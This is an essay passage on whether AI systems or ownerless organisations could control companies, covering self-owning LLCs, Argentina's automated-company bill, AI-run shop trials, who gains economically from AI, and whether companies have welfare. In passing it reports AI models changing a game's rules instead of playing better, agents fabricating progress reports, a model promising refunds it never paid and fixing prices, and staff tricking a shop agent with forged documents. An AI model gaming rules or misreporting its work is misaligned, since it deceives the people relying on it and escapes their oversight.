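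Bayern answered in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that courts rarely strike down a business structure that meets the statute's requirements, and that the method only has to work in one state. Other methods don't require the resignation. For example, two LLCs could each become the only member of the other, which is Iwai's idea with two firms instead of twelve. Each LLC would always have a member, but no human would belong to either.

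It is hard to say who is right until somebody sues and a court has to decide. Such a company would run into practical trouble much sooner. American banks have to identify a human who controls any company that opens an account, and the tax authority requires a human's name before it issues a company a tax number. The woman could give her own name and then leave, but the records would then be false. A company could avoid banks by dealing only in cryptocurrency, but it would have trouble paying rent.

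### A foundation that owns a business

Foundation-owned companies already operate legally in Denmark. A founder gives shares in the company to a foundation and sets out the foundation's purpose in a charter. When the founder dies, nobody inherits the foundation. A board carries out the charter, and the state supervises the board.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes, because its shares carry extra votes. It can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined, even though they receive most of any dividend. If Novo Nordisk paid the $14 dividend from the tax-return example, about $4 would go to the foundation and $10 to other investors.

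The foundation used that power in 2025, when it and the company's board disagreed about how many directors to replace. In October the company announced that its chair and six other directors would leave. Shareholders then elected the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to chair the company as well. The foundation held 77% of the votes, enough to decide the election by itself.

This is good evidence that an organisation without an owner can control one of the largest companies in Europe. But an organisation without an owner can still have people running it. Sørensen and the rest of the foundation's board decided how to use its votes, and people who disliked the decision knew whom to blame.

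In principle, someone could combine these arrangements. A foundation could own a company whose managers were all AI systems, and the foundation's board could approve whatever they recommended. This would be legal, and the board members could still reject a recommendation. Their real influence would depend on whether they ever did, which is hard to tell from a company register.

### Competition for registrations

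LoPucki thinks companies controlled by software would spread even if most governments disliked them. American states earn fees from companies that register with them, and a company can register in a state where it does no business, so states compete to offer the rules companies want. Many scholars approve because they think this competition produces better company law, and one called it the "genius" of the American system. LoPucki replies that companies would mostly prefer to have no rules, and that the competition therefore pushes states towards having no meaningful rules.

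In LoPucki's view, other features of company law make this worse. Software can lawfully have exclusive control of most types of company in most countries, not just American LLCs. A company can quickly move its registration if its home state changes the rules. And many governments don't know who controls the companies they register, so they couldn't tell which ones had no human in charge. If Ohio banned such companies, for instance, they could move to another state or stay without disclosing that no human controls them.

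LoPucki expects organisations with no people behind them to do best in crime. Software has no body for the police to arrest, and the threat of losing one copy may not deter a program that can copy itself. It could rent an office or sign a contract through an anonymous company without anyone realising it was software.

Later events support the argument about anonymity. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring most small companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. The argument about competition seems less certain. States earn most of their fees from ordinary businesses, which have reasons to avoid a state with a reputation for sheltering fraud. The federal government could also override the states if a company run by software did something terrible. LoPucki would probably say that by then it would be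 too late, but that depends on how many such companies there were and what they could do.

### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

In 2026 Argentina's government openly entered this competition. In a Financial Times article on 4 June, President Javier Milei invited AI businesses to a country with no AI regulation, low corporate taxes and a new kind of company. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports Milei's argument that AI systems that use their own judgement in unpredictable settings can't exist as businesses without limited liability, which stops creditors from claiming more than a company owns. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins describes the proposed "non-human corporation" as a full legal person that could own property, hire workers and sue, with or without human shareholders.

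The bill that Milei's government had sent to Congress in late May was more cautious than the article. The bill would create "automated companies", which algorithms or AI could run without human employees, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari*. Such a company would have to put the word "Automated" in its name, as the law firm Marval explains in *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill would also recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which keep their rules and ownership records in software, usually on a blockchain.

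Even a DAO would need some people. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) lists a human representative to sign documents, a compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply, and a founder with unlimited liability for the DAO's obligations from its setup until it is properly registered. The founder's liability would therefore do little for anyone the DAO harmed after registration.

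The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the plan in the Financial Times a few days after Milei's article. Harari argued that a human chief executive fears both prison and the company's bankruptcy, while an AI has only bankruptcy to fear. He also cited experiments by the non-profit group Palisade Research, in which AI models that were losing a game changed the conditions of the game instead of playing better. A company run by such a model might treat a country's laws in the same way. Milei had compared the plan to the invention of the Dutch East India Company, and Harari pointed out that this company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire.

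Milei replies to Harari in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026). He argues that if AI businesses are dangerous, it is better for them to be companies, because victims can then identify and claim their assets. He adds that human managers cheat too, and that nobody abolished companies after Enron's accounting fraud. In his view, the Dutch East India Company's power came from the army and treaty-making rights the state had given it. Milei also thinks Harari contradicts himself by saying both that an AI is reckless because it can't go to prison and that it will do anything to avoid bankruptcy. If bankruptcy is death to an AI, he argues, it should be more careful than a human executive.

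The point about the Dutch East India Company seems right. But the argument about assets only works if the company has enough of them. Suppose a company with $10,000 is considering a plan with a 90% chance of earning $5,000 and a 10% chance of doing $1 million of damage. The most it can lose is its $10,000, so on average it gains $3,500 by going ahead:

$$0.9 \times 5{,}000 - 0.1 \times 10{,}000 = 3{,}500$$

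If we count the victims' losses, the same plan loses $95,500 on average. Human-run companies face this temptation too, but they sometimes resist it, partly because a manager might go to prison. A government could replace that deterrent by making automated companies buy insurance for the whole $1 million, since an insurer would charge more to cover the plan than the company would gain from it.

An AI that ran a single company and had been trained to keep it in business might be very careful to avoid bankruptcy. One that ran a thousand small companies could let a few fail, as LoPucki suggests, and would lose almost nothing.

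Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told senators in June that there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe than others, according to Ybarra's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026). By August the government had changed its mind. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) called the change radical and said the full Senate would not vote before the second week of September. On 20 August the bill was still in committee, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), and the government had not yet published the new wording.

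Bullrich said the responsible party could be a "legal person" and therefore another company. If that company could also be automated, the rule would achieve nothing. Argentina's existing law may prevent this, because according to El Cronista it doesn't allow a company without persons behind it, and any companies among those persons must act through humans. Such a rule has to apply to every company in the chain, since two automated companies could otherwise serve as each other's responsible party.

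The reversal is some evidence against LoPucki's argument. The government wanted the registrations and had announced the policy in a foreign newspaper, but it still dropped the policy's most distinctive feature after objections at home. This is only one case, and a smaller country with a legislature less inclined to object might have kept that feature.

### What American states have banned

Some American states have moved in the opposite direction. The website Mentat mentions laws in Idaho and Utah declaring that AI is not a legal person. Idaho passed its law in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Both laws also deny personhood to animals and natural features such as rivers. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023.

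These laws would do little to stop Bayern's vending-machine company. The program running it doesn't need legal personhood, because the LLC already has it. A state that wanted to prevent such companies would have to regulate who can run them. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do this by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers.

Company law already contains some rules of this type. Delaware, where most large American companies register, requires every director of a corporation to be human, but it gives the members of an LLC wide freedom over how to run it. England requires every company to have at least one human director. English law doesn't recognise AI as a legal person, and Trowers & Hamlins found no proposal before Parliament to change that. Wyoming allows more automation than most places. Since 2021 it has let a DAO register as an LLC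 and declare that algorithms manage it.

So the law usually requires an organisation to name a human somewhere, but it is much less strict about what that human does. An automated company could have one director who only signs its accounts once a year. This would satisfy a rule requiring a human director and give prosecutors someone to charge, but it wouldn't give anyone much control over the business.

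### AI that ran real shops

In 2018, LoPucki wrote that most commentators thought software as sophisticated as the best Go programs could run a profitable business. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs tried something close to Bayern's example when they let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was little more than a fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payments. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message.

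The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and Claudius bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. Someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It gave discounts to Anthropic's staff, who were nearly all of its customers. For a while it told people to pay into an account that didn't exist.

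Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better tools had done much better. The business had expanded to New York and London and now rarely had a week in which it lost money. Making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped most. An AI chief executive meant to keep Claudius focused on profit helped much less, because it approved most requests for generous treatment.

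The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported on a similar machine in its own newsroom, which lost hundreds of dollars. Its journalists persuaded Claudius to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation, and one of them forged board documents to overrule the AI chief executive.

These losses were tiny, but a company with no people behind it would have had nobody to put in more money or reject the forged documents. People also did much of the work in the trials. Andon Labs staff carried in the stock, and people set up the payment systems and rebuilt the software after each failure. Anthropic and Andon Labs, rather than Claudius, would have been responsible for anything that went wrong.

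In 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up in which all his colleagues were AI agents. He wrote in Wired that the agents made up progress reports about work they hadn't done. When he joked about a company trip, they discussed plans for it until they had used up the $30 of credit that kept them running. They eventually helped build a working prototype, after he limited how much they could talk.

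Newer models have done far better in simulations. In one by Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, finished with about $8,000 on average. It also promised customers refunds that it didn't pay, and in a version with competitors, it arranged to fix prices. Simulated customers can't complain in person, so these profits may overstate what it would earn in a real shop.

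In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna a real shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease. Luna chose what to sell, advertised for staff and interviewed them by phone. In a sense this reverses the usual worry about automation, because people were working for an AI manager. But Andon Labs had taken the lease and formally employed the staff, so the staff had a human-run company to turn to if Luna treated them badly.

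None of these businesses owned itself, and none would have lasted long without people. The 2025 models are now several generations old, so their mistakes with metal cubes are weak evidence of what an AI could manage today. Between the first trial and Luna's shop, the AI's abilities changed much more than people's legal and financial role did. If that continues, AI systems will be able to run a business long before anyone lets them do it without a human owner.

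### Anthropic's shares

A company can also separate control from money while leaving both with people. Anthropic did this in its plan to sell shares to the public, which Fortune described in its October 2026 article *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust will choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, but they may not hold its stock directly. A single share, which carries 50.1% of the votes, decides nearly every other question. It belongs to a company that the seven co-founders control. Public investors will have almost no say in what Anthropic does, though they can profit if it does well.

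The founders have each promised to give away 80% of their equity, and they won't lose any votes by doing so. A founder with $1 billion of stock could give away $800 million and keep the same power over Anthropic. An economist who traced only the money would conclude that this founder had given up most of their stake, even though the gift hadn't changed whose goals the company serves.

The lack of a powerful owner therefore doesn't show that a company controls itself. Anthropic's public shareholders have little power and its trustees have no direct financial stake, but a reader of the filing could still name the people who can replace the directors, whereas Bayern's LLC would have no such people.

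If the founders donated their stock to foundations, however, organisations without owners would collect that part of Anthropic's profits and could save it for as long as their charters and the law allowed. People would still control Anthropic itself. The founders' special vote ends if their holding company includes fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

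## Who has gained from AI so far

People still run the companies that make money from AI, and most of those companies ultimately have human shareholders, so the gains can be traced through the real economy roughly as in the example of the tax-return firm. But the real figures can't simply be added together, because estimates of customers' gains come from surveys, figures for workers' pay from national accounts, and many of the profit figures from company reports. Most of the figures also cover only the United States.

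### What people would want for giving up AI

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so prices can't show how much they value them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and all similar tools for a month in return for a sum of money, which they picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. Fewer people refuse as the offer rises, and the researchers fitted a curve to the refusals. The area under this curve gives the average payment a user would need, which was $124.50 a month. With 115 million users, that makes

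$$124.50 \times 115.3\ \text{million} \times 12 \approx 172\ \text{billion dollars a year}$$

The same method gave $116 billion in July 2025. Two of the researchers had put the figure for 2024 at $97 billion in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

The average overstates how much the typical user values AI, because half of users would give it up for $11.48 a month or less. If everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be only about $16 billion. On a curve with this average and median, more than two-thirds of the total comes from the part above $100, so the total depends mainly on the minority who value AI most. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* also attributes the gap between the average and the median to a small number of users who get unusually high value from AI.

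These users may have named higher prices than they would accept if someone really offered them the money. But 12% refused even $500, and the calculation excludes anything they would want above that amount, as well as all users over 64.

A more serious problem is that people may need AI because everyone else has it. A lawyer might refuse $500 to give up a chatbot because rivals would keep theirs, even if the whole profession would be just as well off without chatbots. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a similar effect with social media in 2023. College students wanted about $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid about $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. The effect is probably weaker for chatbots, which are less social than TikTok. But nearly half of the people in the AI survey used AI for work, where they may be competing with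 other users.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that consumers get most of the gains, because the estimated $172 billion gain to consumers is far more than the $14.2 billion that AI companies were expected to earn from them worldwide in 2025. That forecast dates from July 2025 and the industry has grown enormously since, but the conclusion is probably still right for chatbots. The survey found no significant difference in how much money users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude wanted in exchange for giving up AI, which suggests that the tools are close substitutes. Someone who would want $500 to give up all of them might want very little to give up just one, and no company can charge much more than that smaller amount.

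### How much innovators usually keep

History also suggests that customers should do well. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business had kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the figure as about 3%. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the estimate is based on the finding that innovators initially keep about 7% of the value as extra profit. Rivals then catch up, and that profit shrinks by about 20% a year while everyone else continues to benefit from the innovation.

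In a simplified version of the calculation, φ is the share the innovator keeps at first, δ is the rate at which the extra profit shrinks, and *r* is the rate at which investors discount future money. The innovator's share of the total value is then

$$\varphi \times \frac{r}{r+\delta}$$

A discount rate of 9% roughly reproduces Nordhaus's result. The other rows of the table are invented cases for AI.

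| Case | Kept at first | How fast the extra profit shrinks | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's average | 7% | 20% a year | 2.2% |
| Rivals catch up quickly | 7% | Halves every year | 0.8% |
| High prices, but rivals catch up quickly | 30% | Halves every year | 3.4% |
| A few companies keep their lead | 30% | 5% a year | 19% |

Fast progress pushes AI developers towards the second and third rows because it makes last year's AI obsolete. They would reach the fourth only if they stayed ahead for a long time, perhaps because their AI helped them build the next model or because few rivals could afford the computers.

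But even if the 2.2% figure holds for AI, owners could gain much more than it suggests, because it leaves out the normal return on investment and AI needs a lot of investment. Companies now spend about $840 billion a year on American data centres and the equipment inside them (Furman, 2026, *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*). If that money earned an ordinary 8%, investors would collect about $67 billion a year from each year's spending, even without any extra profit.

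Nordhaus used the estimate to question the dot-com boom. Shares in "new economy" companies gained about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which might have made sense if those companies could keep 90% of the value they created. The title of Nordhaus's 2005 paper, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, refers to the mistake of expecting innovators to keep most of the value they create. An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold would not stay rich for long if everyone else could learn the trick.

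Investors may be making this mistake again. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their value more than tripled while the rest of the market rose by about half. These prices could still prove reasonable if AI creates so much value that even a small share of it would justify them.

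### Workers' falling share

American workers received 52.8% of business income in the second quarter of 2026, the smallest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. This measure covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed. A broader measure compares employees' pay and benefits with the income of the whole economy. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that workers got 49.6% by that measure in the third quarter. 2026 is on course to be the first year since at least 1929 in which they get less than half.

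Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of income falls. If an economy's income grows by 6% while workers' share drops from 53.7% to 52.8%, their total pay rises by about 4%. The share also combines all employees' pay, so a bonus for an AI engineer raises it just as a cleaner's wages do.

Most of the decline in the US labour share happened too early for AI to have caused it. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech that the share was between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). A chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. AI seems a more plausible cause of the latest drop. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) notes that the share was still 53.7% in the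 first quarter of 2026, so it fell by almost a percentage point in three months. But oil and gas companies were also making unusual profits at the time because of the Iran war, and the labour share doesn't show how much of the drop came from each cause.

Researchers have looked for AI's effect more directly by studying hiring. Hamel and Zanini (2026), in *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, describe two studies with conflicting findings about young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025, while experienced workers kept their jobs. Drago and Laine would expect this pattern if companies replaced workers starting with the most junior. However, a 2026 study led by Morgan Frank found that conditions in these occupations began to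 worsen in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were ending a hiring spree. Both studies could be partly right, since AI may have worsened an existing slump.

AI's effect on pay seems to have been very small at first. In 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who followed workers in 11 occupations in Denmark, ruled out average effects on earnings of more than a percent or two in the first two years after ChatGPT's release. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, but hardly any of this turned into higher pay. Employers or customers gained if workers used the saved time to do more work. Any workers who took longer breaks instead also gained, but wage statistics don't include that benefit.

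*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, found that AI's effects on American jobs were still small and somewhat mixed. The staff mostly finished their analysis in June 2026, and AI has improved a lot since then. Still, the evidence so far that AI has taken income from workers as a group is weak, and the fall in workers' share of income would be a serious problem even if AI had never existed.

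### Which companies are making money

Most of the income share that workers have lost seems to have gone to profits. Estrada (2026), in *Record corporate profits*, summarises an analysis by Fortune's Shawn Tully in which American companies' after-tax profits reached 13.37% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the third quarter of 2026, about double their usual level between 1945 and 2003. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, puts the figure at 12.2%, more than twice the 5.8% of 2000. The two figures probably differ because statistical agencies publish profits both with and without adjustments for inventories and worn-out equipment.

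On Tully's figures, profits rose by about $830 billion in a year while GDP rose by about $1,870 billion. The rise in profits equaled 44% of the rise in GDP, although American companies earned some of that money abroad. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), profits on the bureau's adjusted measure rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and by another $206 billion in the third.

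AI explains only part of this. Tully also points to the energy windfall from the war, and Baker's comparison of industries shows that fossil fuel profits have risen most since 2019, by 590%. Profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics and by 292% in chemicals (mostly drugs). Over the same period, the economy grew by about 54% before adjusting for inflation. Baker blames weaker unions, less competition, lower corporate taxes and stronger patents and copyrights, all of which could raise profits without AI.

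Within the AI industry, hardware suppliers have done best. According to Phillips (2026), in *A golden age of corporate profits*, Goldman Sachs expected two chipmakers, Nvidia and Micron, to produce more than a third of third-quarter earnings growth among the large companies in the S&P 500, and AI infrastructure companies as a group to produce more than half. Carollo and colleagues found that the data centre boom had also raised the price of memory chips, so some of the suppliers' gain comes at the expense of laptop buyers.

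Some of these profits may also reflect accounting timing. Suppose a chipmaker sells a cloud company $100 of chips that cost $30 to make. The chipmaker reports a $70 profit immediately, but the cloud company deducts its cost over five years, at $20 a year. Their combined profit is $50 higher in the first year, even if nobody ever uses the chips. It is $20 lower in each of the next four years, unless the chips earn something or the cloud company's next order offsets the cost. Profits can therefore look strong as long as spending keeps growing.

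AI developers are in a very different position. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but it had an operating loss of $567 million, so it spent about $1.03 for every dollar it received. In the tax-return example, the company that rented out the AI model got most of the suppliers' $15. At Anthropic's rate of spending, that company would pass on all of this money and a little more to its own suppliers, landlords and staff. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

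Anthropic may still have gained from AI despite one loss-making quarter. It made an operating profit in the quarter before, and it is now a much bigger company with far more computing power, which counts as a gain in the goals sense. Its investors have gained too. Phillips reports that Amazon added more than $50 billion to its second-quarter profit because its stake in Anthropic had become more valuable. That money didn't come from Amazon's customers, and the amount depends on what buyers will pay for Anthropic's shares. National statistics leave such gains out of profits, but newspapers often include them when they report companies' record earnings.

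There is little evidence on how much companies that only use AI have gained from it. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms were using it lightly or not at all. They attribute the recent improvement in American productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI, as does the economist Gregory Daco in Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026). When every company in an industry uses the same AI model, competition may force them to pass most of the savings on to customers, as happened with the tax-return firm. No official statistic separates the profit a bank makes because of AI from the rest of its profit.

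### The effect on the whole economy

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare today's economy with one that had no data centre boom. The boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or about $100 billion a year. Data centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three-quarters of that extra spending went on imports. Much of the early gain has therefore gone to foreign manufacturers and their workers and owners.

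Adding the rise in share prices brings the effect to 0.6% of GDP, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that Americans spend an extra 2.7 cents for each dollar their shares gain, and that this extra spending accounted for about half of the growth in consumer spending in 2025. If share prices fell, people would lose much of this benefit.

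The boom has also hurt some people. In the model, the extra demand leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which makes building houses more expensive. Spending on new factories has fallen by 22% in a year after adjusting for building costs, though Furman doesn't claim that AI caused the whole drop.

The estimate leaves out any improvement in productivity from AI, which Furman thinks is beginning to appear but calls "debatable and not large". In *What If?*, a page about the simulations, he warns that this model tends to produce small effects, partly because its limitations can make it understate them. GDP also leaves out most of the $172 billion in consumer surplus, since people can't spend the value they get from a free chatbot. The two figures measure different things, so one being larger doesn't show that consumers have gained more than everyone else.

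### Who owns the shares

A rising profit share moves income from workers to owners. Most owners are people, but ownership is concentrated. In mid-2025, the richest 1% of American households held about half of all household-owned shares, and the richest 10% held about 87%, according to the Federal Reserve. The poorer half held about 1%. These figures overstate the concentration somewhat because they leave out shares in workplace pension plans, which are spread more widely.

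Households are also only some of the owners. Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke of the Tax Policy Center estimated who held American companies' shares in 2019, including foreign companies' stakes in their American subsidiaries. Their figures are seven years old but cover the groups that matter here. The last column of the table uses their percentages to divide the $24 that went to the tax-return firm's owners.

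| Owner | Share of American company stock, 2019 | Part of the $24 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign investors | about 40% | $9.60 |
| Pension funds and other retirement accounts | about 30% | $7.20 |
| Americans' taxable accounts | about 25% | $6.00 |
| Nonprofits, including foundations | about 5% | $1.20 |

People have a claim to most of this money, even when it passes through an organisation first. A pension fund, for example, owes its assets to its members. Only the nonprofits' $1.20 of the original $100 clearly belongs to organisations that nobody owns. Five percent of all after-tax profits would be about $220 billion a year, though AI is responsible for only some of that.

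The foreign investors are harder to classify. Many are ordinary savers, but some are governments. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, and state funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar have invested in AI developers. A Norwegian can vote for a government that spends the money differently but can't sell a personal share of the fund. Qatari citizens have much less say, so it makes more sense to count the state, or its ruling family, as the one that gained.

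These figures also measure who is entitled to the money, not who controls the companies. Savers in index funds usually let the fund manager vote on their behalf. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that three managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. So an organisation can gain power from people's savings while the savers keep nearly all the profit.

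### Wealth that no person owns

Organisations would be the main winners from AI only if wealth that no person has an owner's claim to were growing faster than people's own wealth. Record profits alone don't show this, and no regular statistic measures it. The Federal Reserve's main accounts group nonprofits with households, so they count a foundation's endowment together with families' savings. A supplementary table separates the two groups, but it doesn't show how much of the nonprofits' wealth came from AI. It also combines foundations that might hold shares forever with hospitals and universities that need the money to pay their staff.

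Individual cases are more informative, and the largest so far is probably OpenAI's. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the business, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also kept the right to appoint the business's directors. Because nobody owns the foundation, this gain belongs to the organisation itself, and measured by assets it is larger than almost any person's gain from AI.

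The foundation has announced plans to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. That would eventually turn about a fifth of its original stake into benefits for people. But if its remaining shares gain value faster than the foundation spends money, it will get richer even as it gives money away. Its published accounts will show whether this happens.

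## Whether an organisation can be better off in its own right

OpenAI's foundation clearly gained assets and more power to pursue its goals when it received its $130 billion stake. It is less clear whether the stake was good for the foundation in the way that recovery is good for a patient.

People already talk as if companies had a good of their own. Takahashi's *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* (2026) describes a company that raises salaries and dividends for no good reason. All the employees and shareholders are better off, yet it seems natural to say the decision was bad for the company. If that is literally true, the company's good can't simply be the sum of its members' good. But people also say rust is bad for a car, and hardly anyone thinks a car has a life that can go well or badly. "Bad for the company" may only mean that the company is now less able to survive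 or do its job.

### What each theory of welfare requires

Philosophers have three standard theories of what makes a life go well. According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain matter, so a company would have to feel something itself to be better or worse off. A chief executive's delight at a record quarter wouldn't count as the company's pleasure. Some hedonists count being pleased *that* something is the case as pleasure, even without any accompanying feeling, and Takahashi thinks a company could be pleased in this way.

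According to desire theories, people are better off when they get what they want, even if they don't enjoy it or never find out. If a company has desires, fulfilling them would therefore make it better off, even if it can't enjoy anything. According to objective list theories, some things, such as achievement, knowledge and friendship, are good for someone whether or not they want or enjoy them. A company can achieve things and arguably know things, but it is hard to see how it could have friends.

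Takahashi concludes that groups can have well-being on most of the theories philosophers discuss. That seems right about the number of theories, but it is weak evidence that companies can have well-being. Philosophers mostly developed these theories for people, who are conscious, so they rarely had to decide whether an unfelt desire counts towards well-being when its owner can never feel anything.

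### How a board can hold a view that most directors reject

A desire theory applies to a company only if the company's desires are more than a label for those of its directors. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this possibility in *Group Agency* (2011), drawing on the way economists explain firms and on a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma.

Suppose three directors are deciding whether to replace their call centre staff with AI. They agree that they should do it if it would save money and customers would accept it, and not otherwise.

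| Director | Would it save money? | Would customers accept it? | Replace the staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. The board could vote only on the last question and keep the staff, but it would then have trouble justifying this to shareholders, because a majority rejects each possible reason for keeping them. Or it could vote on the two conditions and accept the conclusion they imply. The company would then replace the staff although two of its three directors think this is a mistake. If there were a third condition, and each director doubted a different one, the company would replace the staff although every director thought it a mistake.

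Such contradictions needn't be rare. If directors answered the first two questions by tossing coins, a board of three would contradict itself about 9% of the time and a board of nine about 20%. List points out that a group usually can't stay consistent if it settles each question from its members' opinions on that question alone, though it could by always following one director.

Once the board has decided, the company signs a contract with an AI supplier and budgets for the savings, so anyone predicting its behaviour would do better to look at the decision than at what most directors privately think. A sceptic might say that the company's "view" is just a product of the agenda, since the chair could get the opposite answer by asking only the last question. That is a good reason not to imagine a corporate mind separate from the directors, and in *Group agency and social ontology*, List accepts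 that group agency has "individualistic" foundations.

So a company can have an aim that most of its directors don't share. On a simple desire theory, the success of the call centre plan would be good for the company even if Ben and Chloe had hoped the plan would fail.

### Whether reaching a goal is enough

A definition of desire broad enough to include companies may include too much. List mentions that even a thermostat could qualify as a very basic agent, because it registers the temperature, has a target and acts to reach it. Few people would say that warming the room makes the thermostat better off.

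Suppose someone registers a million companies, each run by a simple program whose only goal is to keep one dollar in the bank. Every company meets its goal every year. If reaching a goal is enough for welfare, the founder has created a million beings whose lives are going well. Someone who defends this view could require more complicated desires, but it's hard to say why complexity should make the difference. When a person's plans fail, the failure matters *to* them, and the obvious explanation involves feelings.

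In *Group Agents and Moral Status*, Lovett and Riedener (2021) argue that companies have no welfare because they aren't conscious. In their view, Goldman Sachs has interests only in the sense that a plant has an interest in good lighting. They favour the theory that friendships, knowledge and projects make a person's life better only if the person endorses them, and they treat endorsement as a feeling.

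Takahashi replies that most philosophers reject the idea that only experiences can affect welfare. A man whose wife secretly despises him may be worse off even if he never finds out. But someone can accept this example and still think that only beings capable of feeling have any welfare to affect, which would include the husband but apparently not Goldman Sachs.

Takahashi has a more direct argument against requiring consciousness for welfare. His example is Ian, who lives for 75 years but spends two periods of 30 years in a vegetative state, without the capacity for consciousness. We can still say that Ian's life as a whole was unfortunate. Takahashi concludes that something can have welfare even if only part of it is conscious. In Ian's case the parts are periods of time, but Takahashi suggests that they could also be members of a group. Just as an apple is red because its skin is, a company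 might then have welfare because its staff do.

The inference from Ian to a company is shaky. It's natural to describe Ian as one person who was sometimes conscious, whereas a company's employees are each conscious themselves. Takahashi also grants that what holds across time may not hold across space, since a house with one sturdy wall isn't a sturdy house. The proposal is only a minimum requirement, so a company that met it might still have no welfare.

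A firm staffed entirely by unfeeling AI would fail even this requirement, unless the firm itself were conscious or its shareholders counted as parts of it. Automation could therefore remove whatever welfare a company now has. Takahashi also suggests that if hedonism is true, a company might always have a welfare level of zero, in which case it couldn't become better off however much it earned.

### Whether a company could feel anything

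A company can be aware of something in one ordinary sense, which is that it has the information and can use and report it. List gives the example of the FBI being aware of a fact in an investigation. A university also has something like sleep, when it closes for the holidays and responds only to emergencies. But there is something it is like to have an experience, such as tasting coffee or having a headache, and List doubts that there is anything it is like to be a company.

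List's argument uses *integrated information theory*, which links consciousness to how much the parts of a physical system depend on one another. To measure this, imagine dividing the system into two parts, A and B, at the point where they depend on each other least for their size. The integration, written Φ, is

$$\Phi = H(Y_A \mid X_A) + H(Y_B \mid X_B)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about A's next state when A's present state is known and B's is random. The second is the same quantity for B, with A's present state random.

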